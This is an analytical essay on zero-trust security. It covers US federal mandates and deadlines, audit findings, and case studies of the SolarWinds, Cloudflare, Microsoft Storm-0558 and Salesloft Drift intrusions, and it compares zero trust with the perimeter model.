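Stolen credentials also remain useful. Someone with a personnel employee's login and laptop may still be able to open the personnel database, so intruders will look for accounts that already have the access they want. Rose and colleagues write that zero trust "prevents" compromised accounts from moving laterally, but their example supports the weaker claim that an intruder can go only where the account's permissions allow.

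The remaining threats are less direct. Encryption hides the contents of much internal traffic from the organisation's monitoring tools, which must rely on details such as addresses and timing. An intruder can use stored traffic records and access policies to identify the most valuable accounts. Suppliers' incompatible data formats can make it very expensive to replace a faulty product. NIST also warned that an attacker might trick automated software that helps run the system.

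### SolarWinds

Four months after NIST published this list, the security company FireEye discovered an intrusion that exploited trust in software suppliers and in identity systems. FireEye began investigating its own network after staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's two-factor login. The investigation led to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

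The intruders had entered the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code to Orion updates from March 2020. SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual. A digital signature proves which company issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot show whether someone altered the program before the company signed it. Customers' machines checked the signature, found it valid and installed the update. Orion often had administrative access to the machines it monitored, which gave the hidden code powerful access inside the network.

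SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The intruders pursued only a small share of them. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

At some of these organisations, the intruders went on to attack the identity system. Many organisations, like Google, have a single sign-on system that issues a token after each login. Cloud services accept the token as proof of the employee's identity if its signature is valid. The intruders stole the system's private signing key. They could then forge a token for any employee, record in it that the employee had passed the two-factor check, and use it to read email in the cloud. They did not need the employee's password, so changing it would not have stopped them. The organisation had to replace the signing key.

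The case is strong evidence against trusting systems because they are inside the network. The Orion monitoring server had far more access than it needed, and the federal government's intrusion sensors at the edges of agency networks did not detect the operation. Least privilege could have limited what Orion could change, and blocking unexpected outgoing connections could have cut the hidden code off from its operators.

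The SolarWinds attack is weaker evidence that checking identity on every request would have been enough. A policy engine that relied on the stolen key would have accepted each forged token, however often it checked. Detecting the intruder would have required other evidence, such as an unfamiliar device or unusual behaviour. The attack therefore supported NIST's warning about the control plane as much as NIST's case for zero trust.

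### The presidential order and the 2024 deadline

SolarWinds changed US policy because the affected agencies had followed security advice by buying a widely used product and installing its signed updates. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five days after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel company added to the pressure. *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), the order's text in the Federal Register, rejects "incremental improvements" and calls for trust in digital infrastructure to be proportional to how trustworthy it is. A separate part of the order covers the security of software suppliers, which an agency's internal access checks cannot guarantee.

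The order gave each agency 60 days, until 11 July 2021, to write a plan for zero trust based on NIST's migration steps. Agencies also had 180 days, until 8 November, to adopt multi-factor login and encrypt data in storage and in transit. Civilian agencies had to report their progress every 60 days, and any that missed the 180-day deadline had to explain why in writing. The order's definition stated that zero trust "can ensure that the damage is contained" after a device is compromised, which was optimistic, like NIST's claim about lateral movement.

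On 26 January 2022, Shalanda Young, acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' budgets and management, issued more specific instructions in memorandum M-22-09. The memorandum, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), set these deadlines.

| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
| --- | --- |
| 25 February 2022 | Name someone to lead the work |
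| 27 March 2022 | Submit a plan and budget estimate, and start reporting internet addresses outside the .gov domain |
| 26 May 2022 | Define a first set of categories for sensitive documents |
| September 2022 | Accept reports of security flaws from the public |
| 26 January 2023 | Offer the public a phishing-resistant login on systems that support multi-factor login, stop requiring special characters and regular password changes, and open one internal application to the internet |
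| 30 September 2024 | Meet the memorandum's main zero-trust goals |

Phishing is tricking someone into revealing a credential, often through a fake login page. A code sent to a phone offers limited protection, because the fake page can collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. The calculator-sized device that Bell Labs used in 1990 has the same weakness. A modern security key includes the website's address in the reply it signs, so a reply made for a fake site does not work on the real one. Young required agencies to use this kind of login, or the government's identity cards, for staff and contractors, and to stop accepting text messages, one-time codes and phone prompts for their routine logins.

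Federal policy adopted BeyondCorp's central idea by requiring each agency to choose at least one moderately sensitive application that had been available only internally and make it work safely over the internet without a VPN. Young wrote that users "should log into applications, rather than networks". Agencies also had to consider at least one fact about the device when granting access, and to plan how to divide their large internal networks into isolated parts.

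Young also addressed the conflict in Kindervag's 2010 proposal, which called for both encrypting and inspecting internal traffic. Agencies had to encrypt all web traffic, including internal traffic, and to encrypt DNS lookups wherever the technology allowed. Young warned them against keeping a key that could decrypt everything, because an intruder who briefly obtained it would defeat the encryption across the agency. The memorandum suggested reserving close inspection for systems that hold sensitive data and have few, predictable connections. Elsewhere, agencies could look for suspicious patterns in traffic without reading its contents.

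Even the 2024 goals were modest compared with NIST's tenets. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) describes the aim as a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity". Agencies had to pay for the first two years from their existing budgets or other government funds.

### Maturity levels and the military's plan

Young organised the goals around a maturity model from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The model divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. Monitoring, automation and governance apply to all five. An agency can use the model to see, for example, that its login security is much more mature than its control over data.

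The second version of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, from April 2023, has four stages, called traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. For logins, an agency at the advanced stage uses phishing-resistant methods, and one at the optimal stage also keeps verifying the user after access begins. The stages describe which controls an agency has in place and, unlike Heat-ray, do not measure how far an intruder could spread.

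The Defense Department published a separate strategy in November 2022. It lists 152 activities under seven pillars, treating monitoring and automation as pillars of their own. The department's organisations must complete 91 activities, the "target" level, by the end of September 2027, three years after the civilian deadline. The other 61 lead to an "advanced" level for systems that need more protection.

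Biden's successor amended his order in June 2025 but kept its focus on zero trust, according to *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government.

### What NIST learned by building it

In June 2025 NIST published *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on 19 example systems that it had assembled from commercial products. The work involved 24 technology companies. The laboratory contained four simulated organisations, a branch office and a coffee shop, all with ordinary network equipment. Each simulated organisation still had a firewall at its edge.

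The team started with what a typical organisation might already own. Its first three systems used existing identity products to make access decisions and protected only on-premises resources. The next three added cloud resources and tools for discovering unknown devices. The remaining 13 used microsegmentation, software-defined perimeters, or cloud services that combine networking with access control, and many used more than one of these.

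Many first-phase products could not exchange the information an identity system needs to make access decisions. Two of the early systems could verify users and the condition of their devices, at login and later. But neither verified the identity or condition of the server holding the resource, and neither could stop an unknown device from joining the network. A later system had no product that could calculate a trust score and work with its policy engine, so it could not use that part of NIST's 2020 design.

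Adding more decision points also meant that each might have only part of the evidence about a request. One might have a record that a laptop had failed a security check, while another had detected suspicious behavior by the laptop's user. They usually did not share this information, so each might allow a request that the combined evidence would rule out. In one system, a Forescout product could receive the results of failed laptop checks from Microsoft's device manager but could not send its own findings back. Administrators also had to maintain separate rules for each decision point, which made the overall policy hard to understand. Wool had found a similar problem with complex firewall rules two decades earlier.

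Borchert and colleagues also list obstacles outside the laboratory. Many organisations lack a good inventory of their devices and applications, a clear record of what each job requires, or knowledge of which systems communicate with one another. Google had spent years collecting this information before it could move its employees. In 2020, NIST had predicted that most organisations would run zero trust and perimeter security side by side for an indefinite period. The 2025 guide excludes industrial control systems, so it contains no tested design for the kind of plant network that Slammer disrupted at Davis-Besse.

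## What zero trust has stopped and where it has failed, 2020 to 2026

By the end of 2026 most large organisations had a zero-trust programme, but few had extended it to all their systems. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of zero trust with the perimeter model, so the evidence for its effect comes from insurers' records, breach statistics and investigations of individual intrusions. In the best-documented success, access checks kept an intruder with stolen credentials out of systems that those credentials did not cover. The worst failures involved stolen keys and tokens that such checks accepted as genuine.

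### Plans and coverage

Young's memorandum gave US civilian agencies until 30 September 2024 to meet its main goals. Nearly two years later, only five of 22 large civilian agencies had addressed all the federal guidance that auditors checked, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The five were the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

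The headline of FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) overstates the audit's findings, because the audit examined agencies' plans rather than their working systems. The completeness of a plan does not show how many systems an agency has protected. Twenty of the 22 agencies had full plans. NASA had a partial plan, and the Department of Health and Human Services was tracking its component agencies separately instead of writing a central plan.

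GAO also checked whether agencies had documented how far zero trust had progressed on their most valuable and sensitive systems. Thirteen had done so for all of them, six for some and three for none. The nine with incomplete or missing documentation included the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of CISA, which wrote the maturity model that agencies use to assess their progress. GAO advised several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying who and what uses their systems. Without that list, an agency cannot tell which permissions each account needs. Officials cited limited staff and funding, among other reasons.

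An earlier GAO audit came closer to measuring the technology itself. In June 2025, GAO reported that 21 of 23 agencies had not yet fully implemented the network security and data protection capabilities of a CISA programme that helps agencies monitor their networks.

Officials had been more optimistic at the start. In a 2022 survey reported by Security Magazine, 63% of respondents expected their agencies to meet the requirements on time or early. A more recent survey of 275 federal technology and security leaders, advertised in Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice*, found that only 13% enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, applications, employees' devices and cloud services. Because the two surveys asked different questions and both promoted products or services, the difference between 63% and 13% does not measure a decline.

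The Defense Department has until the end of September 2027 to complete its 91 target-level zero-trust activities. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* reports that the department's 58 components had completed 14% of them by February 2025, 27 months into the strategy. The department does not seem to have published a newer figure. To finish the other 86% in the 31 months then remaining, it would have to work about five times as fast. That may be easier than it sounds, because preparation for many activities can finish at about the same time.

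Even full compliance would leave much of the department uncovered, because the 2027 deadline applies only to unclassified and secret IT systems. The department's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gives 2030 as a notional date for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The advanced level follows in 2032 and 2033.

Progress within the department is uneven. GAO found in 2025 that four of the department's 24 major IT business programmes had no plan for meeting the deadline. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs shared military networks, and its Thunderdome design passed 152 zero-trust tests in April 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. But *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency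 was still looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity system, which the agency called the "critical first layer" of zero trust.

Paul Stanton, the general who runs DISA, said that giving a military command a complex zero-trust system and expecting it to cope without training "is a dream" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

*Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024), by the research and advisory firm Gartner, found that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. But the strategy typically covered half or less of an organisation's environment and mitigated a quarter or less of its overall risk. If all the organisations were the same size and each adopter covered half its systems, zero trust would protect about 32% of all systems. The coverage and risk figures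 are presumably respondents' own estimates, and risk is much harder to estimate than coverage.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

A good test would compare otherwise similar organisations with and without zero trust. It would have to be large because serious breaches are rare. If 2% of organisations suffered one in a given year and zero trust halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to decide which half-finished programmes count as zero trust.

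The US insurer At-Bay reported in 2025 that customers running their own VPN equipment were several times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as customers with no VPN it could detect. Coalition, another insurer, attributed 58% of the ransomware incidents it handled in 2024 to break-ins through VPNs, firewalls and similar appliances.

These figures are good reason to worry about VPN appliances, but they do not compare VPNs with zero trust. A customer without a detectable VPN may have a zero-trust gateway, or it may be a small firm that rents all its software and has no internal network worth attacking. Companies that run their own VPNs probably also have more old servers. Coalition's 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its customers own such an appliance, because if nearly all do, intruders will often come in through one. Insurers also learn only about attacks that lead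 to a claim, so quiet espionage is mostly missing from their data.

In the 2025 edition of Verizon's annual breach report, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of breaches, and 22% of that exploitation was aimed at VPNs and other devices at the network's edge, up from 3% a year earlier. Flaws in edge devices were therefore the way in for about 4% of breaches. This is far below Coalition's 58%, partly because Verizon counts many kinds of breach besides ransomware, and partly because the 4% leaves out intruders who logged in to a VPN with a stolen password. The rise from 3% to 22% is more informative than either level, although a few widely exploited products can change such a figure a lot in one year.

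Measuring how far an attacker could spread through a network would be an easier test of zero trust than counting breaches, because an organisation could run the Heat-ray calculation before and after introducing it, without waiting for an attack.

### Flaws in VPNs and in their replacements

A VPN appliance has to accept connections from the whole internet, and anyone who takes it over is already on the internal network. A modern appliance also runs a large program with a web interface, whereas Cheswick and Bellovin recommended a small, simple gateway. The owner usually can't install monitoring software on the appliance.

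In January 2024, intruders were combining two flaws in Ivanti's Connect Secure VPN. The first let them bypass the login without a password, and the second let them run commands on the appliance. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the product within about two days. CISA also had to take two of its own systems offline after intruders exploited the Ivanti products it used.

Zero-trust access products replace the VPN with a service that checks each user and connects them only to approved applications. In August 2025, researchers from the security firm AmberWolf presented flaws in such products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. One service did not properly verify the signature on a login token, so an attacker could pose as a legitimate user. Another had a key built into its software, and anyone who extracted the key could read several customers' logs.

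Each customer must patch its own VPN appliance, and many are slow to do so, whereas a cloud supplier of a zero-trust service can fix it once for everybody. Until it does, a flaw may expose every customer at once. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a zero-trust service may also reach only the applications that one user could open, whereas a VPN often gives access to a network. How much this helps depends on how narrowly the customer has written its access rules.

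### Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies and sells zero-trust products, has published an unusually detailed account of an intruder inside its systems. The intrusion began at Okta, which supplies Cloudflare's single sign-on service. On 18 October 2023 Cloudflare discovered an attack that used a token stolen from Okta. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a prompt response had contained the attack.

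Cloudflare then meant to rotate all of the thousands of credentials that the Okta breach had exposed, replacing each one so that the stolen copy would stop working. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed four because it mistakenly believed they were unused. All four belonged to outside services or programs rather than to people.

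| Credential that Cloudflare did not rotate | What it opened |
| --- | --- |
| Token for the Moveworks service | remote access to the company's Atlassian system |
| Account for the Smartsheet application | administrative control of Jira, Atlassian's bug database |
| Account for Bitbucket | the source code repositories |
| Account for an Amazon cloud environment | an app marketplace, separated from customer data and the main network |

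The intruder began trying these credentials on 14 November but failed to log in to Okta or Cloudflare's dashboard. The next day the Moveworks token got the intruder through Cloudflare's gateway, and the Smartsheet account gave access to Jira and the internal wiki. The gateway was working as designed, since the token was valid. On 16 November the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare closed the first one. On 22 November the intruder installed a remote-control program on the Atlassian server, then downloaded 76 source code repositories to it. Cloudflare could not confirm that the repositories had left the company but assumed they had.

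From that server the intruder tried and failed to reach the build system, the network configuration, internal metrics and the systems that manage alerts and software releases. The intruder also failed to get into a console server in an unfinished data centre in São Paulo, where Cloudflare was not enforcing its access rule.

Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys with limiting how far the intruder got, and compare the effect to bulkheads confining a flood to one part of a ship. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare hired, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. The incident is better evidence than any of the adoption surveys, because the intruder tried specific routes and the logs record what happened. But Cloudflare had a product to sell, and an investigation of one company can't establish how far the same intruder would have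 got behind a well-segmented perimeter, especially since firewall rules were part of the defence.

The published counts also understate the danger of the intrusion, because they cover only what the intruder chose to open. The intruder opened 36 of about 2.06 million Jira tickets, 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 120 of 11,904 repositories, but had administrative control of Jira and could probably have read most of its tickets. The intruder chose carefully, opening items that included tickets about ways around two-factor login and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

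Detection took longer than containment. The intruder had been active for nine days when an automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled that account within 35 minutes and the fake employee account 48 minutes later. The remote-control program stayed in place until the following day, and the last sign of the intruder came almost 19 hours after the alert.

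Cloudflare then spent over a month checking that the intruder had no remaining access. It rotated more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found no sign of intrusion, and replaced it anyway. A company with fewer engineers would have struggled to do this.

The original mistake was an inventory error like those that had troubled Google. Google's personnel database updates BeyondCorp when an employee leaves, but no similar event marks the end of a program's account. A program also cannot touch a hardware key to prove it is present, so the strongest login checks did not apply to the credentials the intruder used.

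### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

A few months before the Cloudflare intruder used four limited credentials, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a key that could create credentials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, describes the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board links the group to the Chinese government and notes that security companies also connect it to Operation Aurora, the campaign that led Google to build BeyondCorp.

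Microsoft's email service accepts login tokens that carry a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so, so it still worked. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let tokens signed with it open company and government mailboxes too.

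Together these gave the group access to what the board called "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The group used the key against 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

In the SolarWinds case, the intruders took signing keys from individual customers, who could replace them. This time the key belonged to the supplier, so the State Department could not revoke it. A strong password, a security key and a fully patched laptop would not have protected a department employee, because the intruders bypassed the login that checked them.

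The department caught the intrusion because it could still watch for odd behaviour. It had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which analysed a log of who opened which messages. The department noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the alert fired several times the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had given false alarms before, but staff investigated and called Microsoft. Only customers who paid for a premium service had access to the log. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge. The case supports NIST's tenet about collecting information more than its tenets about checking access.

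Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the intruder was using forged tokens. Its investigators then developed 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including a quantum computer and a dishonest insider. When the board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how. The company had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and told the board in November that it was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March.

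The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It reported that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for letting a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company onto its corporate network in 2021, a problem similar to the one companies had faced with laptops twenty years earlier. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, said soon afterwards in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security.

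### The Salesloft Drift tokens, 2025

Companies also let other suppliers' programs act inside their accounts. Many businesses use Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. To record these conversations, Drift needs access to the business's customer database, which often runs on the cloud service Salesforce. The business approves the connection once, and Drift receives an OAuth token, a credential that lets it use the database without a password or another login while the token is valid.

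Salesloft kept tokens like this for hundreds of customers. Intruders got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole them, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

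*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders counted the records in each account, then exported large volumes and searched them for passwords and keys to other cloud services. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce because they used valid tokens from an approved program.

The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, all of which sell zero-trust products, as Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) reported. At Cloudflare, the intruders looked around on 9 August and copied customer support cases between 12 and 17 August. Customers had sometimes pasted keys or logs into these cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to control its services. It replaced the tokens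 and saw no suspicious use of them and no intrusion into its infrastructure.

The permissions attached to each token determined the damage. Some customers had also connected Drift to their Google email, but Larsen and colleagues found that the intruders could open only the accounts specifically linked to Drift, and that very few were affected. The Salesforce tokens gave access to support cases, contacts and sales records across a whole company. A chatbot that records sales conversations may not need to read old support cases, so least privilege would probably have reduced the loss at many victims, though it could not have prevented the theft at Salesloft.

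Shorter-lived tokens might have helped too, since up to five months passed between the first access to Salesloft's platform and the thefts from customers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not mention the token theft. Customers who read it had little reason to search their data for exposed passwords until Google's warning six days later.

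### Cloud One and faster attacks

In late November 2026, news broke of an intrusion into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including ones that handle personnel records and track bombs and missiles, on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relies on five anonymous sources. One said the intruders had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote.

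That detail comes from a single source, and Reuters could not establish who the intruders were or whether they took anything. *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, states that the breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems. The Air Force has not disclosed which zero-trust controls Cloud One had, so it would be premature to count the case as a failure of zero trust. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) drew the milder lesson that zero trust is a moving target rather than an end state.

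The response was disruptive in any case. According to Reuters' sources, the Air Force paused the transfer of further applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrative rights. Applications already on the platform could not receive updates, just as the technology industry was disclosing new serious flaws. When many applications share one control plane, doubts about it can stop routine security work on all of them.

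Reuters also described growing anxiety about intruders who use AI models to find weaknesses quickly across large cloud systems. At the conference Harper covered, Stanton called AI an "accelerant" and said the military would have to automate its defences to keep up, but he warned that its networks were too complex for automated changes to be safe yet. Neither report quantifies how much faster intrusions have become.

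In the earlier cases, Cloudflare's staff needed 35 minutes after an alert to disable one account, Microsoft needed ten days to work out how Storm-0558 was getting in, and the Drift tokens worked for 12 days after the thefts from customers began. An intruder who can search an account and copy its contents in minutes would finish before any of these responses. Limits on what an account or token can access work without an alert, so they lose less of their value as attacks speed up.

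## What carried over from the perimeter to zero trust

Zero trust kept most of the perimeter model's tools, including firewall rules like those that helped contain Cloudflare's intruder in 2023. It changed what evidence those tools use, how often they check it, and which part of the system everyone has to trust.

| Feature | Perimeter model | Zero trust | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering at a gate | A firewall between the internal network and the internet | An enforcement point in front of each resource or small group | Kept |
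| Central policy | One set of rules for the site's boundary | One set of rules for many gates | Kept |
| Least privilege | Mostly limits which machines and ports outsiders can reach | Limits what each account, program and device can reach | Kept |
| Complete mediation | Covers traffic that crosses the boundary | Should cover every request | Kept as an aim |
| Segmentation | A DMZ and some departmental firewalls | Many small zones | Kept |
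| Logging | Mainly at the gateway | At every enforcement point and on devices | Kept |
| Network location | Enough to earn access | One fact among several | Dropped as sufficient evidence |
| Admission once for all | Lasts until the device disconnects | Each resource needs its own permission, which the system can withdraw | Dropped |
| The trusted part | The interior | The control plane | Changed |

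### The tools that stayed

Zero trust still depends on the first of the four assumptions behind firewalls, that all traffic passes through the gate. Rose and colleagues expect all business traffic to go through at least one enforcement point, except for a few basic services such as DNS servers. This assumption can fail under zero trust too, as it did with Google's direct routes to printers and Cloudflare's console server in São Paulo. But a gap in front of one server mainly exposes that server, while the consultant's line into FirstEnergy exposed a corporate network and the power plant connected to it.

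A US government programme called Trusted Internet Connections shows how security checks moved beyond the network boundary. Its first two versions required agencies to consolidate and monitor their outside connections, and treated the network behind them as trustworthy. The second version listed the filtering, monitoring and login checks that agencies should install at the boundary. The third allows such checks at any enforcement point along the data's path. According to Rose and colleagues, many items on the earlier list already fitted zero trust.

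Access policy remained centralized. Cittadini and colleagues report that evaluating every rule in one place let Google change its rules faster and more consistently, and gave investigators a single log. But one team could not handle the settings for every application, so the staff who run each application write its settings, and the team that runs the proxy tests and publishes the combined settings.

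Google's guide to zero trust acknowledges that a perimeter network can also have least privilege, strong authentication, sophisticated firewalls and logging, but says that an intruder inside a trusted zone can still do widespread damage. Zero trust lets administrators write much narrower rules, including some that a packet filter can't express. In two such examples from Ward and Beyer, only finance staff on managed non-engineering devices can open a finance application, and reading a bug report may require less trust than changing it.

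Zero trust keeps the perimeter model's aim of complete mediation, but neither model fully achieves it. BeyondCorp, for example, checks every web request but checks a remote desktop session only when it begins.

The case for segmentation predates most firewalls. Spencer and Pizio quote a 1990 report by the US National Research Council that advised dividing a large system into parts, letting mail but not file transfers pass between them, and specifying which pairs of machines could communicate. BeyondCorp also divides its network. Osborn and colleagues describe special networks for laboratories and tests, and a quarantine network for devices that have become untrustworthy. On many older office networks, a computer's segment depended on the socket it was plugged into, whereas at Google it depends on the computer's certificate and condition.

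Logging matters even more under zero trust than it did at the perimeter. In *Zero Trust*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, Bellovin explains that unless monitoring is thorough, an intruder can try one machine after another without anyone noticing the failed attempts. Bellovin also cites Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who downloaded a large number of classified documents, and asks why the server did not detect the downloads. Manning had genuine access, so an identity check alone would not have prevented them.

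### What zero trust dropped

Location no longer grants access by itself, but it is still used in access decisions. A resource can refuse connections from abroad, and Osborn and colleagues mention that BeyondCorp may restrict requests from address ranges known to be malicious. A bad location thus counts against a request that might otherwise succeed. Under a scoring system, a good location can still help, as it did for the accountant's login in the earlier example, but the request also needs other evidence.

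Zero trust has not completely eliminated the practice of admitting users once for everything. Bellovin points out that a company can't ask people to log in for every operation, so it needs single sign-on, with credentials that last for several hours or the rest of the day. An intruder who takes over an employee's computer can also use those credentials until they expire or the system cuts off access.

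### Why firewalls survived

Taken literally, zero trust would put every server directly on the internet and rely on identity checks. Bellovin objects that this would expose buggy code to attackers, an objection he also made in the 1990s.

Google avoided this problem by keeping its servers behind access proxies. Bellovin considers these proxies essentially firewalls, although they grant privileges according to user and device instead of network position. The 1994 argument for one strong gate still applies to them, because every application sits behind the same standard program, which is easier to get right than hundreds of different ones.

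Google kept ordinary network filters too. Ward and Beyer describe a strictly managed access list between the unprivileged office network and the rest of Google's network. In 2023, Gonçalves and colleagues reported that the company's microsegmented VPN could set up fast connections "through the corporate firewall", so Google still had a firewall nine years after it first described BeyondCorp.

Rose and colleagues name modern firewalls among the devices that can serve as enforcement points in a zero-trust architecture. They advise against building microsegmentation from simple packet filters, which are costly to administer and slow to adapt. Spencer and Pizio report that even the Jericho Forum listed firewalls, preferably on individual devices, among the products it wanted.

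Old systems are another reason firewalls have lasted. Rose and colleagues write that an organisation with an existing network can rarely build a pure zero-trust design from scratch. They expect organisations to migrate one business process at a time, so they predict a long period of mixed architectures. During that period, the same identity systems, device management and event logs have to work for both models. The firewall still protects the systems that have not moved, so removing it early would expose them without giving them better checks.

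### How far an intruder could get

According to Bellovin's slides, everyone in a zero-trust network still has to trust the certificate authority and the people who run it, the permissions database, and the access proxies. If an intruder controls the log server, nobody will notice failed break-ins elsewhere. Bellovin calls Google's design "a low trust architecture" because it has far fewer machines that everyone must trust.

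A company that buys zero trust as a service also has to trust the supplier. SC Media points out that some suppliers decrypt all of a customer's traffic to inspect it, so a break-in at the supplier could expose the customer's data. The forged Microsoft tokens described earlier show how much access attackers can gain when a supplier's security fails.

An invented example shows what this concentration of trust does to an intruder's reach. A company has 500 applications, and an intruder holds an account that can open 12 of them. From there, the intruder has a probability q of taking over the control plane, which would open all 500. The expected reach is:

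12(1 − q) + 500q

| Situation | q | Expected reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open interior, where any foothold reaches everything | not needed | 500 |
| Account reaches 12 applications | 0.05 | 36.4 |
| Account reaches only 6 | 0.05 | 30.7 |
| Account reaches 12, with a better-protected control plane | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Giving up the open interior brings by far the largest improvement, cutting the expected reach from 500 to 36.4. The control plane contributes 25 of that 36.4, so halving what the account can open helps much less than cutting q to 0.01. The control plane contributes more than the account's own permissions whenever q is above 12/512, or about 2.3%.

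The company could also reduce how many applications an intruder can reach through the control plane. Bellovin suggests making broad decisions centrally, such as who may use a database, and detailed ones locally, such as who may read particular rows. He says the local checks, if done properly, can compensate for a hacked authorisation server. Suppose such checks protect 200 of the applications even after the control plane is compromised, so that the intruder reaches 300 in all. At q = 0.05, the expected reach falls to 26.4, which is better than halving the account's permissions. But local checks are harder to administer, and they help only if they do not rely on the same stolen keys.

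The figure of 500 for an open interior exaggerates the advantage of zero trust. In a well-run perimeter network, an intruder who can connect to an application still needs a password to log in, and internal firewalls limit access further. Such a network also has a directory server that an intruder might capture. A fairer comparison would use the same formula for both models, with a larger account reach and a separate q for the perimeter network. Those numbers would have to come from studying the two networks.

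The average of 36.4 applications combines two very different outcomes. In 19 cases out of 20 the intruder reaches 12 applications, and in the other case all 500, including payroll and the source code. If ten intruders each had an independent 5% chance of taking the control plane, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. The formula treats all applications as equally valuable and leaves out theft of a second account and how quickly staff respond. It also leaves out intruders who attack the control plane without first holding an ordinary account, as the group that obtained Microsoft's signing key may have done.

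### The dispute over novelty

Some critics see zero trust as a collection of small perimeters under a new name. Network Computing compares the trend to moving the guard dog from the fence to the prized possession, with many small perimeters replacing one large one. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters in some way. Spencer and Pizio say Kindervag's 2010 papers contained little new to people who knew the Jericho Forum's work.

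The name also attracts suspicion. Gligor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it a buzzword in the lecture *Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (2022). ISACA's *Zero Trust Does Not Imply Zero Perimeter* argues that fashionable use has removed much of the term's technical meaning. Kindervag rejects the criticism. *5 Zero Trust Myths Busted by John Kindervag and Michael Farnum*, published by Illumio, which sells segmentation software, lists "new packaging for an old security concept" among the myths.

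Defenders of zero trust say that the kind of evidence has changed. In *Random Thoughts on Zero-Trust Architecture* (2023), Michele Chubirka says that the boundary is now identity combined with the sensitivity of the data, and that access is closed by default. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended closed defaults in 1975, and firewalls adopted them, so identity is the stronger part of the claim. Simmonds, of the Jericho Forum, made a related argument, telling Spencer and Pizio that "there is no more perimeter" once it has shrunk to protect a single thing.

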